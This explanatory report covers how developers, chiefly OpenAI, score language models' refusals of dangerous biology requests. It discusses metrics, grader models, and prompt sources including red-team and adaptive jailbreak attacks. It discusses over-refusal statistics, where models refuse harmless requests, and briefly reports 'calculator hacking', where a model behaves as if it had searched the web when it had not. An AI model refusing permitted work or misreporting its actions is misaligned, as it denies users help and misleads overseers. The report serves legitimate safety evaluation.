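# Refusal of dangerous biology requests: attack prompts compared with production prompts

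## Which biology requests a model should decline, and how its answers are scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can discuss biology at any level, from school lessons to troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Some of that knowledge could help someone build a biological weapon, so developers train their models to decline the most dangerous requests and test how well the training worked before releasing them. Testers give the model a set of prompts, a grader labels each answer safe or unsafe, and the developer publishes the share of safe answers in a system card, its report on the model's safety tests.

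The share of a model's answers that are scored as safe depends on the prompts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives two figures, on the same metric, for a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. Its answers were safe on 96.9 per cent of risky prompts that resembled real user traffic and on 87.9 per cent of prompts from biosafety specialists who were trying to make it fail. The answers OpenAI counts as safe include many that are not refusals, so readers need to know its scoring criteria to interpret either figure.

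### The classes of biological content

OpenAI sorts biological content with a taxonomy that it derived from a threat model, a description of who might misuse the system and by what steps. Outside biosecurity and virology specialists helped develop the threat model. Two of the taxonomy's main classes cover dual-use biology, knowledge or work that serves legitimate research but could also help cause harm.

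| Class | What it contains | Behaviour wanted from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help tied to real bioweapons processes and unlikely to have any legitimate use | Refuse every request |
| High-risk dual use | Help that gives meaningful uplift in designing, modifying, growing, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating biological agent | Withhold detailed, actionable help; stay at a safe, high level |
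| Low-risk dual use | General explanations and overviews that would not directly equip anyone for laboratory work, computational research or the purchase of materials | Answer at that general level |

A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used the same taxonomy and the same two training rules. Under those rules, the model should refuse all requests for help with weaponization and never give detailed, actionable help on a dual-use topic.

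The classes apply to the model's answers as well as the user's requests. A user may request high-risk help, such as a working procedure, and receive low-risk content, an account of the underlying biology without the details needed to do the lab work. OpenAI counts that exchange as a success. High-risk and low-risk content can cover the same subject and differ only in level of detail. In the card for GPT-5.6, a 2026 model family, OpenAI says detail matters because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting across multiple steps, which a general explanation does not provide.

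### Why the boundary is hard to draw

High-risk dual use is the difficult class. OpenAI's definition includes help with self-replicating agents even when the purpose is a vaccine or a drug. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may need the same method and ask for it in the same words. A rule based only on the prompt must then treat them alike, so it either denies the researcher help or gives it to the attacker.

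*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), an OpenAI paper, traces the problem to how the company trained its earlier models. Refusal training sorts prompts into two groups, those the model should answer fully and those it should decline, so the model learns to judge what the user seems to intend. In the paper's pyrotechnics example, OpenAI's o3 model gave a full technical answer to one question and flatly refused a differently worded request for the same information. In biology, such training leaves policy writers with two poor options. They can forbid whole subjects, such as virology, or accept that the model will give dangerous detail in response to some innocent-looking requests.

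OpenAI has since switched from judging the request to judging the answer. According to Yuan and colleagues, its revised policy on illicit activity is based on "meaningful facilitation", or whether a response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Procedural guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas for wrongdoing can all do this, while a broad overview usually doesn't. The user's intention still matters if they state a clear wish to do harm, in which case the model should decline even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

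A second remedy is to find out who is asking. With ChatGPT agent, OpenAI announced a trusted access programme that would give vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences detailed answers to dual-use prompts but still block help with weaponization. The company has also built a separate series of models for biological research, and it limits the preview of one of them to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners (*GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an adjustment in the other direction, a stricter boundary trained into the model. The company can switch it on in high-risk scenarios, and the model then gives only restricted answers to a wider range of dual-use prompts.

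The same detailed answer can therefore be correct for a vetted laboratory and a violation for an ordinary account. An answer scored "unsafe" in published results broke the policy that applied in the test, but it would not necessarily have helped anyone do harm. Scores that measure compliance with different policies cannot be ranked against each other, such as Astra's 0.977 at its stricter boundary and its 0.970 on dual-use prompts at the standard one.

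Specialists disagree about which biology requests a model should decline. OpenAI acknowledges that its policy may conflict with expert assessments because experts do not fully agree on dual-use technologies. It considers needless refusals the more likely error because it set the policy conservatively. Sixteen specialists attacked ChatGPT agent before its release, and in 25 of their 179 submissions the model seemed to them too restrictive in a harmless conversation.

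### Refusals and safe completions

A model can refuse a risky biology prompt, with or without an explanation. It can also discuss the topic in general terms and leave out the operational detail, which OpenAI calls a safe completion. Or it can give help that the policy forbids, which makes the answer unsafe. Older models had little training in safe completions. OpenAI introduced the method with GPT-5 in August 2025, which is why its newer models can score well on safety while refusing comparatively little.

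Yuan and colleagues describe two stages of training. In the first, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a prompt and the written safety policy, and records its reasoning and answer. A second model then removes the unsafe examples. In the second stage, OpenAI trains the new model on the remaining examples with the policy text removed from the prompt, so the model has to apply the policy without seeing it. The examples teach it to answer harmless questions in full, to give a safe completion where the policy restricts the content, and to refuse, with a short reason and some alternatives, where it cannot safely help even in part.

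The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward tells the training process which ones to favour. Each answer receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward *r* is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

In an example with invented values, a model that gives full instructions in reply to a dangerous request is as helpful as possible (*h* = 1) but severely violates the policy (*s* = 0), so it earns a reward of 0. A curt refusal is safe (*s* = 1) but of little use (*h* = 0.2), and earns 0.2. A high-level explanation with pointers to legitimate resources is just as safe and more useful (*h* = 0.7), and earns 0.7. Helpfulness includes indirect help, so a model can also earn a good reward by explaining its refusal and offering alternatives.

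To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained to give safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts than the version trained to refuse, and about as safe on benign and openly malicious prompts. A comparison of o3 with GPT-5 pointed in the same direction, but it is weaker evidence because those two models differ in much besides safety training. OpenAI ran both comparisons itself.

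### What not_unsafe, refusal rate and over-refusal measure

Take a test with *N* answers. Let *R* be the number of refusals, *S* the number of other answers that keep to the policy, whether high-level or complete, and *U* the number of unsafe answers, so that *R* + *S* + *U* = *N*. OpenAI's main safety metric for most of these tests, not_unsafe, is the share of answers that do not break the relevant policy:

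not_unsafe = (*R* + *S*) / *N* = 1 − *U* / *N*

The refusal rate is the share of prompts that go unanswered because the model declined or, in a test of the whole system, because a filter around it stepped in:

refusal rate = *R* / *N*

Over-refusal needs a different denominator, because it concerns only requests that the model should have answered. If a test contains *B* benign prompts and the model refuses *R*<sub>B</sub> of them, then:

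over-refusal rate = *R*<sub>B</sub> / *B*

OpenAI reports one minus this last figure, which it calls "not overrefuse", so that a higher number is better in every row of its biology tables.

An invented batch of 100 answers shows how far apart these measures can lie.

| Type of prompt | Refusals | Safe answers | Unsafe answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 19 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| High-risk dual use | 6 | 41 | 3 | 50 |
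| Benign biology | 3 | 27 | 0 | 30 |
| All prompts | 28 | 68 | 4 | 100 |

Here not_unsafe is 96/100, or 0.96, and the refusal rate for the same 100 answers is 28/100, or 0.28. Anyone who took the refusal rate for a safety score would conclude that the model had given dangerous help 72 times, when it did so four times. The over-refusal rate is 3/30, or 0.10. If the developer retrained the model to refuse the 41 dual-use prompts to which it had given safe, high-level answers, users would lose 41 useful answers and the refusal rate would rise to 0.69, but not_unsafe would stay at 0.96.

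A model that refused every prompt would score even higher on not_unsafe, at 1.00, but its over-refusal rate would also be 1.00. A safety score is therefore of little use for assessing a model's judgement unless it is reported with a figure for benign prompts. Even together, the two figures don't account for the six refused dual-use prompts in the table, which might well have deserved a high-level answer, because not_unsafe counts those refusals as passes and the other measure covers only benign prompts.

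OpenAI's published results show the same tension. The card for GPT-5.6 compares several models on severe, dual-use and benign biology prompts. GPT-5.4 Thinking had the highest not_unsafe scores on severe (0.961) and dual-use (0.955) prompts, but scored only 0.696 on benign ones, refusing about three harmless requests in ten. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of its family, was somewhat less safe, at 0.943 and 0.911, but refused only about one harmless request in 90. OpenAI then reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 0.998 on severe prompts, 0.970 on dual-use prompts and 0.978 on benign ones. Compared with Sol, Astra was safer with only a small rise in needless refusals, from 1.1 to 2.2 per cent, so training can improve the trade-off between the two errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the new version of Sol raised its dual-use score from 0.911 to 0.945, but gives no over-refusal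 figure, so the improvement could reflect finer judgement or simply more refusals.

The names of the measures can be confusing. OpenAI titles its biology table "Biology Model Refusal Evaluation", but the table's safety rows count all safe answers, not only refusals. The general safety metric in OpenAI's Astra card, the "safe completion rate", covers all responses and actions that the company's policies do not disallow, including refusals, whereas Yuan and colleagues use "safe completion" only for the partial, high-level answer.

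A refusal that would pass a safety test counts as a missing answer on a knowledge test, so a cautious model can appear to know less than it does. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies catastrophic biological risk, found that Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused between 35 and 90 per cent of the questions in some of its expert-level biology sets. It therefore reports a "refusal-corrected" score, the share of correct answers among the questions that the model did not refuse. For one of its own tests, OpenAI reports a second score that counts every refusal or safe completion as correct, which raised GPT-5.4 Thinking's result from 65 to 83.8 per cent.

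### How a grading model assigns the labels

A test may involve tens of thousands of answers, too many for biologists to read, so OpenAI uses language models as graders. The paper on safe completions by Yuan and colleagues describes the procedure most fully. They drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, had each model answer every prompt four times, and graded each answer separately. A reasoning model judged whether the answer violated the content policy for that category of prompt. It used a rubric in borderline cases but had to label every answer either 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe. Averaging these labels gives a score of the same form as not_unsafe.

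The grader also rates each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 4, and the researchers average that rating over safe answers only, to avoid crediting useful but forbidden help. ItLabels each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious without considering the answer. Yuan and colleagues concede that intent is partly subjective and that their classifier leans towards caution, marking some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. Results for "malicious" prompts may therefore include requests from people with ordinary reasons for asking.

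A label of 0 or 1 also doesn't record severity. An answer that violates the policy slightly gets the same score as one that gives real help with a weapon. When GPT-5's fast version scored worse than its predecessor on one category of sexual content, OpenAI had researchers read the answers, and they judged the violations to be of low severity. The newer biology tables recover part of this information by putting severe and dual-use prompts in separate rows, which at least divides the prompts by what is at stake.

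Graders make mistakes in both directions, and a wrong label shifts a published score just as a change in the model would. The usual check is to compare the grader's labels with human labels on a sample of the same material. OpenAI did this for a grader that looks for factual errors and found that it agreed with humans on 75 per cent of claims. After examining the disagreements, OpenAI's staff concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the human reviewers did. Agreement with people is therefore an imperfect standard, particularly when the people are not specialists or the rule is vague.

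The best-documented expert check in biology is of a different model, the monitor that reviews ChatGPT agent's output for dangerous content. OpenAI says that biology experts labelled each of the monitor's test examples by hand and calibrated their judgements against one another. It reports no comparable agreement rate alongside its not_unsafe scores for biology. Experts have also reviewed the results of attack campaigns. In one campaign against GPT-5, OpenAI reviewed 60 apparently successful attacks and decided that two were false positives of the grading rubrics. For ChatGPT agent, 16 submissions exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI says that in each case it either fixed the problem or, after manual review, decided that its policy allowed the content. An answer can evidently score high on an expert's rubric without breaching the policy.

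The same model's score can also change when the grader or the policy changes. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that scores from different system cards are generally not directly comparable. Comparisons within a single table are safer because the company reruns earlier models for them.

### Model scores and system scores

ChatGPT has several safeguards, and most of the scores above measure only the model-level one, which is the model's own trained behaviour. OpenAI also describes system-level safeguards for GPT-5.6. Activation classifiers monitor the model's internal signals for signs that it is about to produce harmful content, a fast topical classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a language model called a safety reasoner compares these conversations with the threat taxonomy and blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI reviews and bans suspicious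 accounts, and its trusted access programme sets different limits for vetted organisations. The biology figures for not_unsafe and over-refusal cover the model's response alone. Outside testers may work under similar conditions. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI disabled its system-level biology filters so that the testers could probe the model's capabilities more deeply. A not_unsafe score of 0.879 therefore means that the model gave unsafe answers to 12.1 per cent of the test prompts, but it does not show how many of those answers the other safeguards would have blocked.

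## Where the test prompts come from

To interpret a figure such as 0.879, a reader needs to know who wrote the test prompts and how the testers chose them. Developers get these prompts from five main sources.

| Source | Who writes the prompts | How testers select them | Share that is dangerous | Separation from training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative production sample | Ordinary users | At random from recent traffic | Very small | Seldom stated |
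| Filtered production set | Ordinary users | By classifier score, past failure or complaint | Large, depending on the filter | Seldom stated |
| Synthetic prompts | A model or a template | To a specification | Whatever the designer chooses | OpenAI holds out some prompts and some of the models that write them |
| Red-team prompts | People trying to make the model fail | Often because the attack worked on an earlier model | Nearly all | Seldom stated |
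| Adaptive attacks | A person or model that reads each answer before writing the next prompt | No advance selection | Nearly all | OpenAI holds out whole attackers |

The dangerous shares are rough because OpenAI generally publishes scores for its test sets without a breakdown of their contents.

### Two ways to sample real conversations

WildChat is a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, recorded in 2023 and 2024 with the users' consent. OpenAI has sampled it in two ways, and a developer could truthfully describe either sample as "real ChatGPT conversations". The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) uses a filtered production set, made up of the 200 conversations in each category whose last user message scored highest on a moderation classifier, a model that rates text for harmful content. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan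 and colleagues, uses 100,000 conversations drawn at random, which are representative of WildChat but not of current traffic.

A classifier filter tends to select prompts that contain alarming words, including harmless uses of them, and to miss dangerous requests in bland language. Other filters have other biases. For example, OpenAI tests factual accuracy on conversations that users flagged as containing errors, and it warns that error rates on them will be much higher than in production.

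After applying any of these filters, testers can cluster the selected conversations into groups of similar cases and draw from every group, so that one common pattern doesn't fill the whole test. In a related example from the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI grouped flagged coding sessions by the user's situation and the model's harmful action to find out what the model was doing wrong, not to choose test prompts. After human review, the groups covered 86.4 per cent of the flags.

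### How Production Benchmarks replaced the standard tests

In February 2025 OpenAI was running several safety tests side by side. These results cover many kinds of harmful request, not biology in particular.

| Test | How OpenAI built it | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard refusal test | Requests for disallowed content | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Challenging refusal test | Harder requests, added to measure further progress | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
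| WildChat | Real conversations with the highest classifier scores | 0.945 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Human-sourced jailbreaks | Attacks collected from red-teamers | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| First red-team set | Attacks developed against o3-mini | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Second red-team set | Requests for risky advice, developed for the deep research model | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

All the scores use the not_unsafe metric except those for human-sourced jailbreaks, which OpenAI reports as accuracy. Three quite different models scored within 0.01 of one another on the standard test, so it is saturated and can no longer show whether a new model is safer than an old one. The WildChat set was close to saturation too, even though a classifier had selected the most toxic conversations for it. Red-team prompts aren't necessarily hard either. GPT-4.5 scored 0.99 on one collection of human attacks and 0.51 on another.

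OpenAI introduced a replacement, the Production Benchmarks, with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. A month later, in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI published the old and new sets together and said it would soon stop publishing the old one. Both sets cover several languages, but the new one consists mostly of long conversations in which the user and the model have already taken several turns.

OpenAI's description of the new set has changed. The GPT-5 card called the conversations "representative of production data" but warned that the set was designed to be challenging. By April 2026, OpenAI was calling them "representative of challenging examples from production data". It said it had built the tests around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. "Production" in the name therefore refers only to where the conversations came from.

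GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 for harassment on the Production Benchmarks, so 17.8 per cent of its answers were unsafe. OpenAI estimated from a roughly representative sample of traffic that about 0.056 per cent of the same model's answers would break the harassment policy, a rate about 300 times lower. Most of a gap that size must come from the choice of conversations, though the two methods may also grade answers somewhat differently.

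Concentrating on hard cases also makes grading errors more visible. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for hate, down from its predecessor's 0.943, and OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows. The nine categories in that table do not include biology, which OpenAI tests separately.

### Prompts written to make a model fail

The simplest synthetic attacks come from templates. StrongReject, an academic test, combines a set of harmful requests with known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a prompt to get round a model's safety training. For GPT-5, OpenAI inserted a known jailbreak into examples from its own refusal test and graded the answers under the usual policies. The designer of such a test decides how many of the prompts are dangerous, and a pure jailbreak test contains only dangerous prompts.

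Models can also write the attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, all written by attacker models. One of these was GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in other models. The attackers were told to get past earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do worse than Astra. Half of the prompts in each area came from an attacker that had not produced any of Astra's training data. This is a stricter precaution than only keeping the test prompts out of the training data, because two prompts by the same attacker may use the same trick.

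People write red-team prompts, which are often reused after the original campaign ends. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI reused attacks from its work on o3-mini and deep research instead of running a new human campaign, reasoning that later models had not yet saturated these sets. Reuse lets evaluators compare models on identical prompts, but it doesn't test how a model responds when an attacker adapts after a refusal.

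Before launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its StrongReject-based test with one in which an attacker probes the model, reads its answer and changes its approach over several turns. The attack strategies come from the company's red-teaming exercises. For Astra, OpenAI tested with attackers it had kept out of training, and it describes them as quite different from those used in training.

OpenAI scores this test by the attacker's budget, the number *n* of attempts allowed. The model succeeds only if all *n* attempts fail to get unsafe help. If the attempts were independent and the model resisted each with probability *p*, it would succeed with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. A model that resisted 99 per cent of single attempts would then withstand 50 in a row only about 61 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the example shows why such a score falls as the budget grows.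 A grading model can also turn a success into a failure by wrongly marking one answer as harmful. OpenAI therefore expects more variable results at large budgets, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls the figures "directional rather than definitive".

The same attacker can produce synthetic or adaptive attacks, depending on how the tester uses it. GPT-Red's saved prompts form a fixed synthetic set, but GPT-Red is an adaptive attacker when it runs in a live exchange with the model under test.

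OpenAI says that the prompts in Astra's biology refusal test "originate from held-out synthetic data, red-teaming, and production data". The biology training data also included synthetic and production examples. "Held-out" clearly applies to the synthetic test prompts, but it may or may not apply to the others. OpenAI reports separate results for severe, dual-use and benign prompts, but not for each source. Astra's dual-use score of 0.970 could therefore combine a higher score on users' requests with a lower one on red-teamers' prompts.

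Mixing sources lets developers test for behaviour that has not appeared in production. To test the monitor that checks Astra's answers, OpenAI used borderline cases from traffic, along with conversations that its investigators wanted the monitor to catch. It then added synthetic examples of behaviour it had not observed in production.

### How resampling estimates what ordinary users will see

None of these constructed or filtered sets shows how often a new model will give unsafe answers in ordinary use. To estimate that, OpenAI takes conversations with an existing model and has the new model answer in its place. Williams and colleagues describe the method in five steps:

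1. They choose user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic with the old model, after removing identifying information. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next answer, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
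4. A grading model labels each answer for every tracked category, and the researchers calculate how common each kind of misbehaviour is.
5. After release, they apply the same graders to real traffic with the new model and compare the rates.

If the grader finds *K* violations among *N* answers, the forecast rate is:

*r* = (*K* + ½) / (*N* + 1)

In a large sample this is almost the same as *K* / *N*. The added half keeps the forecast above zero when the grader finds no violations, because finding none in a small sample does not prove that the true rate is zero.

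To estimate GPT-5.5's harassment rate, OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent GPT-5.4 Thinking traffic, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last answer in each, and labelled the results. The estimate was 0.056 per cent, or 56 answers in every 100,000. It covers the model alone, and OpenAI expects a lower rate in the product because other safeguards block some unsafe answers.

Resampled conversations also look like real use to a model. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real traffic, it classified 5.1 per cent of resampled conversations and 5.4 per cent of real ones as tests. It recognised at least 98.9 per cent of the examples in each group of conventional tests. Those groups covered scheming, coding, mathematics and other subjects, but not biology refusals.

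The sample doesn't fully represent production traffic. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement. They excluded temporary chats, enterprise accounts, employees, file attachments and traffic from the API, which developers use to connect other software to the model. These exclusions matter especially for biology, because anyone planning serious harm has a reason to keep their conversations out of the sample. What users ask also changes over time, and a simulation cannot fully reproduce tools that depend on outside information, such as web search. The team generates only one new answer per conversation, so it does not see how the user would have replied.

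### How the forecasts compared with real traffic

OpenAI has published a check of the method on three releases. Across 60 comparisons, each pairing a model with a category of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. For GPT-5.4, some of the forecasts and outcomes per 100,000 answers were:

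| Category | Forecast | Observed after release |
|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences.

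The team registered its first predictions on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 was released and registered new predictions on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Overall, the forecasts did no better than assuming GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The simulation was more useful where behaviour had changed, beating that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

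The researchers also tested whether the Production Benchmarks predict real behaviour. Over three releases, 13 rates for disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Resampling correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while the benchmarks predicted seven, little better than chance. For instance, when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8 to 4.1 per cent on the benchmark but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in production. Three of the benchmarks' six misses were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not register a change. Developers can use a filtered set to see which hard cases remain unsolved, but its scores poorly predict whether ordinary users will see more or fewer unsafe answers.

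The harassment estimate for GPT-5.5 has no such check. OpenAI later said it had changed the simulation too much to compare that estimate fairly with production rates. It forecast 8.6 harassing answers per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of the GPT-5.5 figure. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the updated method, it found no significant change in harassment, so the difference between the two published figures must come mainly from the change in method. The updated simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's production rates with a median error of 1.2-fold.

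Outside researchers can't sample private traffic, but they can use the public WildChat dataset. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent production data.

Neither version gives a figure for biology. The 20 categories that Williams and colleagues track include violent and non-violent wrongdoing, but there is no separate category for biological weapons. They also note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest deliberately oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, which would combine the coverage of a filtered set with the realistic rates of a representative sample. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents resampling as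 a complement to targeted tests and red-teaming.

### Prompts that fit more than one description

Suppose a real user writes a jailbreak and OpenAI finds it in its traffic. The user was trying to make the model fail, as a red-teamer would, but the jailbreak is a production prompt because the user sent it to a deployed product. Its role in a test depends on how testers select or adapt it. In a random sample, it is one conversation among many thousands. If testers pick it because it worked, it belongs to a filtered production set. If they copy its wording into a template and attach other requests, the resulting prompts are synthetic.

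A "production" test may contain deliberate attacks. OpenAI says its safety tests for users under 18 draw on challenging examples from production, including adversarial ones. Production tests still differ from attack tests in how many attacks they contain and who wrote them.

A model can also write a new prompt from a real one. OpenAI calls such material semi-synthetic. Its semi-synthetic cybersecurity tests start from records of real use, and it considers them much more realistic than its earlier synthetic ones. The semi-synthetic biology examples it mentions are training data based on threat scenarios. This report counts semi-synthetic prompts as synthetic because no user sent the final prompt. Even when they are realistic, they can't be used to estimate how often users make such requests, because the developer decides how many variants to produce. Resampling, by contrast, keeps the user's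 words and replaces only the model's answer. Semi-synthetic prompts can also weaken the separation between training and testing, because a reworded prompt in the test set is not fully new to the model if the original conversation is in the training data.

The hardest case is a virologist's honest question that looks dangerous. If the virologist asked it while using ChatGPT, it is a production prompt, and a classifier may well move it into a filtered set because of its subject. Whether a detailed answer would count as unsafe depends on the policy for the virologist's account, not on the prompt's source or whether it was filtered.

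Testers also collect harmless prompts of this sort on purpose. XSTest, a public set that OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, includes a programmer's question about how to "kill" a running process. Testers choose such a prompt to provoke an unnecessary refusal, so it is not an attack and belongs in the over-refusal score.

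## How large the gap is when one model takes both tests

Two OpenAI system cards from the summer of 2025 score five models on the same two biology tests with the same metric, so the results can be compared directly. One test uses prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs. The other uses what OpenAI calls a "filtered, adversarial sample of production prompts", mostly dual-use and weaponization queries, so even the milder test is far from ordinary use.

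| Model | Red-team score | Production score | Unsafe, red-team | Unsafe, production | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.779 | 0.905 | 22.1% | 9.5% | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| ChatGPT agent | 0.879 | 0.969 | 12.1% | 3.1% | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| o3 | 0.829 | 0.899 | 17.1% | 10.1% | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.921 | 0.957 | 7.9% | 4.3% | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 Thinking mini | 0.936 | 0.968 | 6.4% | 3.2% | 3.2 | 2.0 |

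All five models did worse on the red-team prompts than on the production prompts. The scores are not_unsafe values, so the unsafe share is the remainder. The first two rows come from the ChatGPT agent card of July 2025 and the other three from the GPT-5 card of August.

### Why the gap both narrowed and widened

ChatGPT agent was the first release that OpenAI treated as having High capability in biology, meaning that it might meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The company compared it with o4-mini, an older model below that threshold. Whether the gap between the two tests shrank from one model to the other depends on how one measures it. If *u*<sub>A</sub> is the unsafe share on the attack prompts and *u*<sub>P</sub> the unsafe share on the production prompts, then:

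difference = *u*<sub>A</sub> − *u*<sub>P</sub>

ratio = *u*<sub>A</sub> / *u*<sub>P</sub>

From o4-mini to the agent, the difference between the unsafe-answer rates on red-team and production prompts fell from 12.6 points to 9.0, but the ratio between them rose from 2.3 to 3.9. The difference fell because the improvement in points was larger on the red-team prompts (10.0 against 6.4), where o4-mini had more failures to begin with. The ratio rose because the agent gave 67 per cent fewer unsafe answers than o4-mini on the production prompts but only 45 per cent fewer on the red-team prompts.

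The difference is the number of extra failures per hundred prompts. Out of every hundred prompts of each kind, the agent gives unsafe answers to about 12 red-team prompts and three production prompts, which the other safeguards then have to catch. The ratio is the relative risk, and it shows that training removed a smaller proportion of the agent's failures on red-team prompts than on production prompts. If training had halved both unsafe shares, the difference would have halved and the ratio would have stayed the same. A shrinking difference is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at resisting attacks in particular.

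Ratios can lead to different conclusions depending on which outcome is counted. Dividing the safe scores instead of the unsafe shares gives 0.86 for o4-mini and 0.91 for the agent, which looks like a move towards equality. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of an unsafe answer on the two sets, leads to the same conclusion whichever outcome is counted. It rose from 2.7 for o4-mini to 4.3 for the agent.

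### How much of the gap could be chance

OpenAI publishes neither the number of prompts in each set nor a confidence interval for these scores. Suppose that each set held *n* = 200 prompts and that the model answered each prompt once. The 95 per cent margin of error on the difference would then be:

margin = 1.96 × √[ *u*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *u*<sub>A</sub>)/*n* + *u*<sub>P</sub>(1 − *u*<sub>P</sub>)/*n* ]

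For the agent this comes to 5.1 points. The same assumption gives these ranges:

| Measure | o4-mini | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in points | 12.6 (5.6 to 19.6) | 9.0 (3.9 to 14.1) |
| Ratio | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.8) | 3.9 (1.7 to 9.2) |

With 200 prompts in each set, chance alone would be unlikely to explain either model's gap, but it could explain the change between the models. The difference narrowed by 3.6 points, with a range from a widening of about 5 points to a narrowing of about 12, and the ranges for the two ratios overlap widely. Both models answered the same prompts, so results for individual prompts would probably allow a tighter estimate, but OpenAI gives only the totals. The ratio is especially sensitive to small changes because its denominator is so small. The agent would have given about 24 unsafe answers to the attack prompts and six to the production prompts, and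 one fewer unsafe production answer would raise the ratio from 4.0 to 4.8.

If each score is a simple share of graded answers, the rounded scores can help estimate how many answers were graded. The smallest total that can produce both 0.779 and 0.879 is 140 answers, of which 109 and 123 would be safe. The three red-team scores in the GPT-5 card also fit a total of 140, with 116, 129 and 131 safe answers. Larger totals are possible, so 140 is only a plausible guess. The production set must have yielded more than 500 graded answers, because 500 or fewer could not produce both 0.968 and 0.969. With 140 red-team and 500 production answers, the difference between the agent's scores on the two tests would range from 3.4 to 14.6 points, much as before.

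These calculations treat every prompt as independent, which overstates how much evidence the red-team set provides. The set came from a campaign with only 16 participants, and prompts by the same person may share a technique and so succeed or fail together. The participants were also attacking a pre-release version of the agent, which may have made its gap larger than general-purpose attacks would have. But that can't explain the agent's advantage over o4-mini, because the prompts were aimed at the agent and o4-mini still did worse on them.

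### What happened when GPT-5 took the same tests

In August 2025 OpenAI used both sets again to test o3 and the GPT-5 Thinking models that replaced its older reasoning models. GPT-5 Thinking gave 54 per cent fewer unsafe answers than o3 on the red-team prompts and 57 per cent fewer on the production prompts. So the difference between the two unsafe-answer rates fell by about half, from 7.0 percentage points to 3.6, while their ratio barely changed. The smaller GPT-5 Thinking mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5 Thinking on both sets.

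The choice of prompt set can change which model looks safer. ChatGPT agent did better than GPT-5 Thinking on the production prompts (3.1 per cent unsafe against 4.3) and worse on the red-team prompts (12.1 per cent against 7.9). These differences could easily be chance if the sets are as small as the rounding suggests. The results also come from different system cards, so the graders may have changed.

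GPT-5's red-team score also comes from attacks that were already a month old. When describing the two sets, OpenAI does not say whether it kept those prompts out of GPT-5's training. New live attacks give a partial check. In one campaign, red-teamers who held or were studying for PhDs compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3 side by side and judged GPT-5 safer in 60.0 per cent of comparisons, with a 95 per cent interval of 53.2 to 66.9. In another, they tried to get the most complete answers they could on ten bioweapons-related scoring rubrics, and the two models scored fairly similarly, with o3 often disclosing slightly more. The preference rate cannot be converted into a share of unsafe answers, and a prototype monitor was running during both campaigns. Like the results on the reused prompts, the live results suggest that GPT-5 was safer, but they make the improvement look smaller than a halving.

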